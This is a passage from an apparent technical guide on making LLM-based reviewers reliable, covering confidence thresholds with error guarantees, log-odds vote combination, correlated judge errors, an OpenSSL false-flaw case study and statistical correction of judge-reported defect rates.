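A threshold that just meets the target on the labeled set misses it on the test set about half the time, because the labeled set is as likely to be slightly easier than the test set as slightly harder. The sequence of tests adds a safety margin, yet it covered about as many cases as the simpler threshold. On the chatbot replies, the judgments it allowed matched people's 85.8% of the time, compared with 78.5% when GPT-4 Turbo judged every case. It abstained on 37% of cases, which a person would have to judge.

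The abstentions were sensible because they would send a human reviewer the cases on which people disagree more. On average, 81.5% of human raters agreed with the majority where the system abstained, compared with 90.2% where it gave a judgment.

The savings depend on how the system estimates its confidence. With five simulated annotators, the three-judge system cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 Turbo once about every case. With one, the cost fell to 0.66 times that baseline, while coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%. When 80% agreement was enough, a version without GPT-4 Turbo covered 68.3% of cases at 13% of GPT-4 Turbo's cost.

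### A learned confidence ranking

The procedure works best when higher confidence goes with a lower error rate. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) show in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* that confidence from simulated annotators doesn't always meet this condition. They instead trained a small neural network to produce the confidence from the judge's answer probabilities across many prompts, each with a different selection of labeled examples. They trained it on pairs of cases, one where the judge agreed with people and one where it didn't, to score the first above the second by a margin.

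The new ranking was better on every dataset. With Llama 3 70B as the judge of AlpacaEval replies, AUROC, the chance that a right judgment ranks above a wrong one, rose from 0.62 to 0.70. Jin and colleagues then put it into the procedure from *Trust or Escalate*, with a target of 85% agreement that at least 90% of runs should meet. These are the results with the judges Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-OSS-120B in sequence:

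| Dataset | Runs that met the target: simulated annotators | Learned ranking |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 94.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| TL;DR | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless replies) | 46.9% | 51.6% |

When the sequence started with Mistral-7B, neither method reached 90% on any of the four datasets. The gain also required about 3,000 extra training examples per dataset, compared with the 500 labels that the tests use.

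Poor ranking, which Jin and colleagues blame for the failures, can't fully explain them. It should make the tests stop early and so reduce coverage, but it shouldn't make them accept a bad threshold more often. Chance differences between test samples explain some missed targets, but could hardly explain misses in half the runs. Whatever the cause, a team should check a threshold that comes with a guarantee on labeled cases that weren't used to choose it.

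### A guarantee that holds on average

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, offer a weaker guarantee that needs fewer labels. Their judge compares each pair of texts in both orders, and the program averages the two probabilities. If the judge gives text A a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6, so a preference that depends on the order gets a low confidence. The program then picks the threshold that accepts the most cases while meeting this condition on the labeled set:

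(errors + 1) / accepted cases ≤ target error rate

For a target error rate of 10%, ten accepted cases without an error are enough for *SCOPE*, compared with 29 in the table above. *SCOPE* needs fewer because it limits the error rate averaged over all the labeled sets that a team might have drawn, while the tests in *Trust or Escalate* limit the chance that the team's own labeled set leads to a bad threshold.

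With four open models as judges and a target of 10%, the average error rate over 1,000 random splits was between 9.7% and 9.9%. Because the average was so close to the target, many individual splits probably exceeded it. Coverage ranged from 25% for the smallest model on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, to 98% for a larger one on RewardBench. A company that runs hundreds of reviewers, each with its own labeled set, can accept an average guarantee more easily than a team that runs only one. *SCOPE* also needs the judge's token probabilities, which some providers don't return.

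### Looking for evidence before abstaining

When a judge is unsure because it lacks a fact, the system can give it more evidence instead of escalating to a stronger judge. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tests this on answers to factual questions. The judge first decides from memory whether an answer is correct. If its confidence is below a threshold, the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. If the new confidence is below a second threshold, the system abstains.

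With a target error rate of 20%, a small judge, Qwen3-8B, covered 7% of the answers to one set of questions from memory and 82% with the search. In 14% to 29% of cases, the search made the judge less certain, and the second threshold catches many of these. Web pages change, but the old thresholds still kept the average error rate below the target when the researchers repeated the searches three months later on two sets of questions.

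At a stricter target error rate of 5%, coverage fell to between 0% and 2% for all four judges on two of the four sets of questions. A guarantee can't make a weak judge useful, because the only way to keep the judge's error rate low is to discard most of its answers.

The proof behind the guarantee covers only a pair of thresholds fixed beforehand, but the main experiments search through many pairs and keep the one that accepts the most cases. The paper also reports a more cautious version with a Bonferroni correction. In the main results, another language model decided which answers were correct by comparing them with reference answers, so the error rates are relative to that model's labels.

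### Setting a threshold with about 100 labels

Li and colleagues asked how much accuracy a team loses if a cheap judge settles the easy cases. They used Jev, which returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers, and sent the cases it was unsure about to GPT-6 Astra. Jev's fee was 0.36% of GPT-6 Astra's. They aimed to choose the threshold that escalated the fewest cases while losing at most two percentage points of accuracy compared with GPT-6 Astra alone.

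For each labeled case i, let dᵢ be −1 if only GPT-6 Astra was right, 1 if only the combined system was right, and 0 otherwise. The obvious rule accepts a threshold if the average of these values, d̄, is at least −0.02. Li and colleagues found that thresholds chosen this way lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of simulated trials. A safer rule subtracts a margin for chance, where s is the standard deviation of the values and n the number of labels:

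d̄ − 1.645 · s / √n ≥ −0.02

With about 100 labels, this cut the failures to about 5%, and choosing a separate threshold for each of the two benchmarks cut them to under 1%. In one case, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points on 100 labeled pairs, which the obvious rule allowed. With the margin added, the plausible loss was 4.3 points, so the safer rule chose 0.95.

If the two systems do equally well on every labeled case, s is zero and the formula gives no margin, even with only 20 labels. But by the calculation behind the 59 cases, a loss rate of up to 14% is still plausible after 20 cases without a loss, and up to 3% after 100. A team that uses this rule should therefore set a minimum number of labels.

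Li and colleagues then fixed the whole procedure before testing it on 570 new pairs of answers from two collections where Jev was weak. Jev alone was right on 76.1% of them. The combined system and GPT-6 Astra alone both scored 90.2%, but the combined system sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 Astra and cost 75.5% as much as using GPT-6 Astra alone. On 1,610 mostly easier pairs, an earlier version sent 31% to GPT-6 Astra, cost 41% as much and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone.

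A cheap judge saves little if its confidence is often low, and it does harm if it is often wrong with high confidence. When Jev judged chatbot replies without reference material, its average confidence was 0.91, but it was right only 53.5% of the time. Its confidence didn't separate right from wrong answers at all, so no threshold would have helped. The other two judges in that test did about as badly. When Jev compared two answers with a confidence of at least 0.9, it was wrong in 7.9% of cases where the worse answer was more elaborately written and 1.5% of cases where the better answer was.

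### What a guarantee leaves out

All of these methods assume that new cases come from the same source as the labeled ones. But when Jung and colleagues set the thresholds on replies from some chatbots and tested them on replies from others, 91% of runs still met the 85% target, although coverage fell to 55%. Both sets of replies, however, came from the same website and probably answered similar questions. A threshold set on changes to Python code isn't guaranteed to work for database code, and a new model or prompt for the judge also requires new labels.

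A guarantee on the overall error rate can hide a high error rate in one group. Suppose a system accepts 900 findings about Python, of which 2% are wrong, and 100 about database code, of which 25% are wrong. The overall error rate is 4.3%, which meets a 5% limit even though a quarter of the database findings are wrong. The same problem occurred when Li and colleagues paired Jev with GPT-5.6 Sol. The chosen threshold gained 0.8 points on RewardBench and lost 4.8 on JudgeBench, which has harder questions. The combined loss was only about 0.1 points because five sixths of the pairs came from RewardBench. Only 32 of the 96 labeled pairs used to choose the threshold came from JudgeBench.

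A team can protect an important group by setting a separate threshold for it, but each group then needs its own labels. A 5% limit with 95% confidence requires at least 59 labeled accepted cases per group.

The guarantee also covers only what the system accepts. For a reviewer that reports problems, an error rate below 5% means a precision above 95%, but it may still miss most of the real problems. These studies used comparisons between texts and checks of mostly short answers, where every case has an answer to compare with the judge's. None tested the findings of a code or paper reviewer.

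A group of accepted findings can have a low average error rate and still include some that aren't worth reporting. Suppose a system accepts 90 findings that are each 99% likely to be right and 10 that are each 60% likely. The expected error rate is 4.9%, so the group meets a 5% limit. But if a false report does four times as much harm as a true one does good, reporting any of those 10 findings does more harm than good on average. Where the confidence figures are well calibrated, a team should report a finding only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm, and should also keep the whole group within the error limit.

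## Weighting and combining several findings

When several judges answer the same question about a piece of work, a program has to combine their answers into one. If they report different problems, the program has to rank the problems so that a reader knows which to check first. It should combine reports before ranking them, because two reports of the same fault in the same place are one finding with two votes.

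### Adding up log-odds

Suppose three judges assess whether the changed rating function can divide by zero. Two answer "yes" with 60% confidence, and one answers "no" with 90%. Assume for now that their confidence is well calibrated, that their errors are independent, and that "yes" and "no" were equally likely before the judges answered.

A judge that is right with probability p is p/(1 − p) times as likely to answer "yes" when that is correct as when it is wrong. The ratio is 1.5 at 60% and 9 at 90%. Ratios from independent judges multiply, so the odds of "yes" are 1.5 × 1.5 / 9 = 0.25, or 1 to 4. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, in which each vote has the weight

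w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The two "yes" votes have a combined weight of 0.81, less than the 2.20 of the single "no". The probability that "no" is right is 80%. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) traces this rule to Nitzan and Paroush.

A majority vote ignores confidence, while a threshold ignores every vote below it. Here is how the three methods treat two sets of votes:

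| Votes | Majority | Only votes of at least 80% | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" at 60% twice, "no" at 90% | yes | no (90%) | no (80%) |
| "Yes" at 70% five times, "no" at 85% | yes | no (85%) | yes (92%) |

The threshold gives the right answer in the top row, but with too much confidence, because it discards the two votes against that answer. In the bottom row, it lets one judge's vote override five others.

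Review questions rarely start at even odds. A calibrated confidence already includes the base rate b, so adding up n of them counts the base rate n times. The program has to subtract the extra copies:

combined log-odds = Σᵢ ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) − (n − 1) · ln(b / (1 − b))

In the earlier example, a judge's report deserved a confidence of 31% at a base rate of 10%. If two such judges independently report the same fault, the plain sum gives 16%, as if the second report were evidence against the fault. The corrected sum gives 64%.

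The lack of a report from a judge is also usually weaker evidence than a report. With recall r and false-alarm rate f, a report adds ln(r/f) to the log-odds and the lack of one adds ln((1 − r)/(1 − f)). For a judge with a recall of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, a report adds 2.3 and the lack of one subtracts only 0.2. A program that counts each missing report as a full vote against a finding will discard real faults that only one judge reported, and lose much of the benefit of pooling several models' findings.

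### What weighting gained in experiments

Weighting votes reduces the influence of a panel's weak judges, but the panel often still does no better than its best judge. Rozza and colleagues had nine small models answer 1,560 questions, most of them multiple-choice. A majority vote was right on 63.0%, a vote with log-odds weights on 73.0%, and the best single model on 75.0%. The panel beat that model only when votes could be split, so that a model that gave one answer in five of eight draws and another in three had its vote divided five to three. This version was right on 76.9%. Rozza and colleagues estimated its weights from the models' agreement with one another, without labels. The gain over the best model came mostly from mathematics problems, where that model was weak.

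The judges in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* show a similar pattern on JudgeBench, the set of 350 answer pairs. A majority vote of 38 judges was right on 70.4% of pairs and a log-odds vote on 73.9%, but a panel of the three best judges was right on 80.3%. The paper argues that weak judges are worth keeping once a team has corrected the combined confidence with labeled cases. Its evidence is hard to accept. After the correction, it reports an average log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability that the panel gave to the correct answer) of 0.016. Each wrong answer has a log loss of at least 0.69, because the panel gave the correct answer a probability of at most one half. At most 2.3% of the answers could therefore have been wrong, although the panel was wrong on a quarter of the pairs before the correction.

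On the same benchmark, Tian and colleagues found no gain from weighting 14 judges' votes by their stated confidence, as the weighted and plain votes both scored 80.0%. A likely reason is that they added the confidence figures directly instead of adding their log-odds. When the figures are added directly, two judges at 60% total 1.2 and outvote one at 90%, just as in a majority vote. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) also uses plain confidence, but multiplies the three judges' figures by fixed weights of 6, 3 and 2. The first judge at 70% (4.2) then loses to the other two at 90% (4.5 combined).

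Log-odds have the opposite weakness, since they magnify overconfidence. One judge with 99% confidence outweighs eleven with 60%. A team should correct the confidence figures before combining them, or use each judge's measured accuracy instead.

Two other experiments had mixed results. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), one small model answered each question 16 times, and weighting the answers by a stated score from 0 to 10 beat a plain vote. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), a weighted panel was more accurate than the other panels on a set of hard multiple-choice questions, but slightly less accurate than the strongest single model.

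A model can also replace the vote. Tian and colleagues gave one model all the judges' answers, confidence figures and explanations, and asked it to decide. Qwen3-235B was right on 86.3% of the pairs. GPT-4o was right on 49.7%, because it overturned the majority wrongly 112 times and rightly 6 times. The added complexity may not be worth it, since a majority vote over ten runs of DeepSeek-R1 alone was right on 85.4%.

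### Five judges, or one judge five times

If five independent judges, each right 80% of the time, all answer "yes", the odds that they are right are 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, which is a probability of 99.9%. If the five are copies of one judge that always make the same mistakes, the probability is still 80%.

Counting copies of a judge as separate votes can also reverse the answer. Suppose two judges at 70% answer "yes" and one at 80% answers "no". Under the formula, "yes" wins by 1.69 to 1.39. But if the two "yes" votes come from copies of the same judge, they should count as one vote, and "no" wins by 1.39 to 0.85.

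Real judges fall between these extremes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies how one sentence related to another, for example whether it followed or contradicted it. The majority of 100 human annotators set the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. With k judges and an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

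k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For the nine models, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. On a second set of similar questions, the best member scored 84.2% and the panel 77.7%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Some of these errors may be defensible answers to ambiguous questions, but even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes.

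Using models from different companies made their errors only slightly less correlated. The average error correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Kohli did not test code review, where the correlation may differ.

Repeated runs of one model are worth even less. In their July 2026 audit of judge reliability, Yang and colleagues formed juries from repeated runs at a temperature of 0.7 and tested them on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of replies that includes deliberately misleading ones. The runs' errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. By the formula above, five runs are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes at a correlation of 0.95 and to 1.3 at 0.70.

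The accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 model rose from 46.3% with one run to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This small gain is weak evidence for juries, because the model did worse than guessing, and five independent votes of that quality would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. The effect of correlation between votes is clearer in the errors of the formula that assumes independence. Its predictions for juries on LLMBar were typically off by 7.8 percentage points, but by only 0.8 once Yang and colleagues took the measured correlation into account. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than independent votes would have.

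Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that when judges share certain kinds of error, a rule for combining votes that assumes the judges err independently keeps making a fixed share of mistakes no matter how many judges are added, even if each judge is better than chance. A simple precaution is to average each model's runs into a single vote before combining it with other models' votes.

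Disagreement within a panel is a useful reason to send a case to a person, but agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that a standard measure of disagreement is zero whether a panel is unanimously right or unanimously wrong. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) used a majority of three judges to check claims about office documents. Any two of the judges reached the full panel's verdict on 78% to 89% of the claims. Shaik and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't rule out a bias shared by all three, because they did not compare the verdicts with human ones. Since two judges usually agree, and a third cannot then change the majority vote, a program could make fewer calls by using the third judge only when the first two differ.

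### The OpenSSL flaw that did not exist

In *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), a security researcher describes a month of using language models to look for flaws in widely used software, including OpenSSL, a library that many programs use for encryption. More than 80 agents worked on the first OpenSSL campaign, and they endorsed a serious flaw that turned out not to exist. The ten agents assigned to review the flaw all confirmed it. If they had been independent and each 80% accurate, the odds in favor of the flaw would have been about a million to one.

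The supposed flaw was a padding oracle, which lets an attacker decrypt a message by sending altered copies and watching whether the program treats well-formed ones differently. The agents wrongly assumed that a well-formed copy would give the program the real key. An altered copy yields a wrong key even when it is well formed, so a later check fails and the attacker sees the same response either way. Another agent, which had not seen the earlier discussion, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two with wrong keys returned identical values, confirming that there was no padding oracle.

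Unanimous rejections can be wrong too. In a color-management library, the agents dismissed a real flaw because triggering it seemed to require a 174-megabyte file. The researcher then had another agent look for a smaller trigger, and it found one of 4.8 kilobytes. The flaw is now listed in the public register of vulnerabilities.

After the OpenSSL failure, Agarwal required a practical test before reporting any security flaw. The case study shows that even ten matching reviews can add almost nothing when the reviewers share an assumption. It is one person's work, and the method changed along the way, so it can't show how much each safeguard contributed.

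### What makes a second check informative

A second check is informative if it would probably have come out differently had the finding been false. Suppose a finding has an 80% chance of being real, and each of three possible checks confirms 95% of real findings. The checks differ in how many false findings they also confirm (all the figures are invented):

| Second check | False findings it confirms | Probability after it confirms | Probability after it doesn't |
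|---|---|---|---|
| The same judge again | 90% | 81% | 67% |
| Another model | 50% | 88% | 29% |
| A test that runs the code | 2% | 99.5% | 17% |

Adding another model helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. In one of Agarwal's campaigns, OpenAI's Codex found errors in 3 of 19 fixes that Claude models had approved. But across all the campaigns, the check by another model family accounted for only about 3% of the rejections, partly because it ran last.

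New evidence can help even if the model stays the same. If a judge is unsure whether any code relies on `None`, showing it every line that calls the function is more useful than asking it again. The second judge should receive the claim and the evidence but not the first judge's argument, which could lead it into the same mistake. In another campaign, three agents made the same mistake about byte order in a specification, and a stronger model that started afresh caught it.

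Running the code is usually the most informative check, provided the test measures the right thing. One of Agarwal's tests appeared to confirm a leak in an encryption library, but it had detected its own calculation instead of a leak in the library. Reviewers should therefore also run each test on a version of the code known to be sound, where it should find nothing.

### Ranking findings by expected harm

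Once the program has combined the votes on each finding, it can rank the findings by expected harm, which is the probability that a finding is real multiplied by the harm it would do if real. Here harm is in hours of work that the fault would cost the team:

| Finding | Probability | Harm if real | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible leak of customer data | 30% | 200 | 60 |
| Division by zero for unrated products | 90% | 20 | 18 |
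| Unclear variable name | 95% | 1 | 0.95 |

Sorting by probability alone would reverse the list. The harm figures can be rough, since the leak stays on top as long as the team estimates its harm at more than 60 hours. If checking times differ greatly, the program can divide expected harm by checking time. A leak that takes four hours to investigate would then rank below a divide-by-zero bug that takes five minutes to confirm.

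Keeping probability and severity in separate fields also helps with ranking, because their product doesn't show what to do next. A likely fault needs a fix, whereas an unlikely but dangerous one needs investigation first. The two figures also change for different reasons. A new test changes the probability, while a decision to delay the release may change the severity. The usual calibration test can compare only the probability with outcomes.

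The prompt should tell the judge to assume the finding is real when rating its severity, because otherwise the judge's doubt counts twice. If the judge lowered the harm of the leak from 200 to 60 because it was unsure the leak was real, the expected harm would fall to 18, the same as for the division by zero. The severity rating should also get its own second check. When Agarwal had agents challenge the severity scores of surviving security flaws, the scores fell in 8 of 9 cases.

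### When simple weights are safer

Fitted weights need enough labeled cases to tell the judges apart. If a judge is right on 16 of 20 cases, its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 58% to 92%, which puts its log-odds weight between 0.3 and 2.4. A judge that is right on all 20 would get an infinite weight. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* avoids this by adding one imaginary right answer and one wrong one to each judge's record. The judge with 20 right answers then gets a weight of ln(21/1), or about 3.0, and a judge with no record gets a weight of zero.

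As with checklist answers, equal weights are a sensible default when there are few labels. They also work well when the judges are about equally accurate. In Kohli's main test, weighting nine similar judges by accuracy added only 0.2 percentage points. Fitted weights become worthwhile when the judges differ widely and consistently in accuracy, as they did in Rozza and colleagues' tests. The best judge alone is then also worth testing, since it costs less and may do just as well.

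Weights that correct for shared errors are harder to fit because they depend on every pair of judges, and nine judges have 36 pairs. Balasubramanian and colleagues improved on standard methods with such weights in three tasks with six judges. Kohli's version closed about a fifth of the gap between the panel and independent voting on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on another. With a few hundred labels or fewer, it is safer to give each group of similar judges one vote and put the remaining effort into a check that brings in new evidence.

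## Measuring the error rate of the whole review

A reviewer can fail at any step between the judge's reading and the final decision, so a team has to test the whole system as well as the judge. In *Catching One in Five*, the judge that checked a food-ordering agent noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described faults in the cart or the order confirmation. The scoring form had only three categories, so 113 of the 114 ended up under "brand voice". The program that passed or failed each conversation never read those scores and acted on none of the notes. Testing only the judge's notes would have made the reviewer look far better than it was.

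### Drawing and labeling the sample

The sample must include items that the reviewer passed, because any defects it missed are among them. Suppose the reviewer flagged 180 of 1,000 items. The team draws 100 flagged and 100 passed items at random, and people find 50 defects in the first group and 1 in the second. Each flagged item in the sample stands for 1.8 items and each passed item for 8.2, so the team estimates that the reviewer caught 90 defects and missed about 8, a recall of 92%. Without those weights, the estimated recall would be 50 out of 51, or 98%.

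Even the weighted figure is uncertain. Finding one defect in a sample of 100 passed items is compatible with anything from almost none to about 45 defects among all 820 passed items, so recall could be as low as 67%. As with the threshold tests, if the sample had contained no defects, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. Extra labels are usually most useful on passed items.

People should label the items without seeing the judge's answers. In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), two authors labeled 100 items without seeing the judge's verdict, its reasons or the name of the model that produced each item. If the reviewer reports problems at particular places in the work, the labelers also need to search the work themselves, because checking the reported problems won't reveal the ones the reviewer missed.

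At least two people should label part of the sample separately, then settle their disagreements by discussion or with a third person. If both answers are defensible, neither should count as an error. No one should compare the labels with the judge's answers until this is done. Any label that differs from the judge's answer should then be rechecked, since the label may be wrong, as some benchmark labels in Farrag's audit were. A random sample of the matching labels should be rechecked too, because otherwise every correction would move the labels toward the judge's answers.

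Rechecking can also show where an error arose. For *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how accurately models assess their own limits, one author labeled 420 items with the automated scores hidden and reconciled the differences afterward. Of the 42 disagreements, 40 came from programs that had extracted the wrong answer from a reply, and only one was a labeling error by the automated system.

The test report should give false alarms and misses separately for each question, because the two kinds of error can cancel and make a combined rate look accurate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalog. It made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, but together they moved the measured rate by only 4 percentage points.

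### Why 94% agreement can mean very little

Suppose a person and a judge each answer one question about 200 papers:

| | Judge reports a problem | Judge reports none |
|---|---|---|
| **Person reports a problem** | 2 | 8 |
| **Person reports none** | 4 | 186 |

The judge and the person agreed on 188 of 200 papers, or 94%. But the judge found only 2 of the 10 problems, and a judge that never reported a problem would have agreed with the person on 95%.

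Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, here 0.94. Pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same overall rates but assigned the answers at random. The person reports a problem in 5% of papers and the judge in 3%, so Pₑ = 0.05 × 0.03 + 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.923. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923) = 0.22. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the score of the judge that never reports a problem.

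*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested models as checkers of BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is supposed to be better than the other. A panel of three models agreed with the human majority on 94.9% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did. About 5.5% of the pairs were faulty, but the models caught only about one in nine of them.

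Kappa depends on the base rate of defects. A judge that catches 90% of defects and passes 90% of sound items has a kappa of 0.80 if half the items are defective, 0.59 if a tenth are, and 0.14 if one in a hundred is. For this reason, the workflow study used 50 items that the judge had passed and 50 that it had failed, and its kappa of 0.82 would probably be lower in a stream of mostly sound work. Kappa also doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses. It is useful for comparing raters on the same items, but it can't replace the two error rates.

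### How well people agree with each other

To interpret how often a judge agrees with a person, we need to know how often two people agree. *SLR-Eval* (2026) is a benchmark in which AI agents look for flaws in software design proposals, and language models judge whether each response meets criteria drawn from the original expert discussions. Two people labeled 852 of these decisions without seeing the models' verdicts or each other's labels. They agreed with each other on 89.6% of the decisions (kappa 0.75), and a single judgment by a model agreed with a person 89.9% of the time on average (kappa 0.74).

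A judge can exceed the 89.6% agreement between the two people, although that figure is often called a human ceiling. If the two people made mistakes independently and equally often, each would have been right about 94.5% of the time, and a perfect judge would agree with either of them at that rate. The majority vote of nine model judgments agreed with one of the two people 92.4% of the time.

Similar agreement can also hide a one-sided error. The two people gave the same label in 763 cases. The panel of nine differed from them in 32 of these, and in all 32 it withheld credit that both people had given. The reported shares imply that both people gave credit in about 211 cases, so the panel missed roughly 15% of those. An agent's score from this panel will therefore tend to be too low.

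*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 models with three annotators on 1,994 answers to questions. The models and annotators scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference answer. Pairs of annotators had an average kappa of 0.801. The scores of 36 models correlated at 0.80 or higher with the annotators' average, but only 27 of those models agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. Correlation isn't enough, because a judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low can still correlate almost perfectly.

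Han and colleagues call four of the 27 models "super-consistent" because their agreement exceeded the human average by more than one standard deviation. That standard deviation comes from only three pairs of people, and one of the four models had a kappa of 0.804, so the label probably means little. The task was also easier than most reviewing, since the judges were given the right answer.

Human agreement varies a great deal with the material. Yang and colleagues tested judges on 200 technical questions from the same collection, where the human kappa was 0.562 and the best judge reached 0.620. On PandaLM, a set of paired answers, the human kappa was 0.920 and the best judge's was 0.753. A team therefore has to measure agreement between people on its own questions.

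### What planted errors and users' votes can measure

Planting errors in sound work is an easy way to estimate recall, because the team knows where each error is, but it doesn't measure precision. The recall estimate covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. If a model plants the errors, it may choose ones that other models notice easily, or make changes that aren't errors, as hand checks of earlier benchmarks found.

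*Tampered ML* (2026) describes a good way to check whether planted faults are real. People saw two versions of a research design and chose the better one before learning which contained the fault. They then judged whether the fault was valid. When they had preferred the original, they judged the fault valid in 93% of cases and never called it invalid. A team can do the same with a few dozen of its planted faults and discard those that nobody would mention in a review.

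A developer's vote against a comment may indicate a false alarm, but votes, unlike planted errors, can't reveal missed defects, because nobody can vote on a comment that the reviewer never made. Voters are also a small, self-selected group. Even together, votes and planted errors don't show how common real defects are, so they can supplement a labeled random sample but can't replace it.

### Correcting the rate that the judge reports

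Labeled items also let a team estimate how many defects there really are in work that nobody has labeled. Let θ be the true share of defective items, r the recall and s the specificity, which is the share of sound items left unflagged. The share that the judge flags is

p = rθ + (1 − s)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

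θ = (p + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

If the judge flags 18% of items, and recall and specificity are both 90%, then θ = (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.80, or 10%. The formula corrects the total but doesn't show which of the flagged items are sound.

Recall and specificity are themselves estimates, and dividing by r + s − 1 magnifies their errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives this approximate variance for the corrected rate, where n is the number of items the judge reviewed, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of sound and defective items with labels:

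Var(θ) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·s(1 − s)/m₀ + θ²·r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r + s − 1)²

In the example, the term for specificity matters most because 90% of the items are sound. With n very large and 200 labels split evenly between sound and defective items, the 95% interval is 10% plus or minus 6.7 points. Labeling 180 sound and 20 defective items instead narrows it to plus or minus 5.2 points. The paper recommends labeling about ten of each kind first and using the results to decide how to split the remaining labels.

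The correction can give a less precise estimate than ignoring the judge and using the labels directly. It did so for all seven judges that the paper tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbot replies, but it improved precision with GPT-4.1 mini on the easier AlpacaEval. When recall and specificity are equal, the paper's condition implies that both must exceed about 85% for the correction to help even at the most favorable base rate, and about 93% when 10% of items are defective.

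*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the formula with prediction-powered inference, which corrects the judge's average error without estimating recall and specificity. Suppose the judge flags 18% of all items. In a random sample of 200, it flags 19%, while people find that 10.5% are defective. The judge's rate is 8.5 percentage points too high on the sample, so the method subtracts 8.5 points from 18% and gets 9.5%.

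A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the people's 10.5% and adds only part of the difference between the judge's two rates. With the best weight for this judge, about 0.49, the estimate is 10.5 + 0.49 × (18 − 19), or 10.0%. By Chen and colleagues' formulas, these are the intervals from 200 random labels when the judge has reviewed far more items and the true rate is 10%:

| Method | 95% interval, in percentage points |
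|---|---|
| Labels alone | ± 4.2 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ± 5.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 4.2 |
| PPI++ | ± 3.2 |

PPI++ is the best choice here, but it requires the labeled items to come from the same stream as the unlabeled ones. If the team instead has a test set in which half the items are defective, only Rogan-Gladen remains unbiased, provided the judge's recall and specificity are the same on the test set as in the stream.

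That condition often fails. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. With one judge, r + s − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, which is much too large a gap. A code reviewer's error rates could differ just as much between changes written by people and changes written by a model.

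Having too few labels can cause a more obvious failure, a corrected rate below zero. In the study of recommended titles, one catalog had only three labels for estimating specificity, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. The formula also breaks down when the judge flags nothing. If the judge raises no false alarms either, the corrected rate is zero for any recall above zero, and if recall is also zero, the formula divides zero by zero. This happened to the ordering agent's reviewer in one batch.

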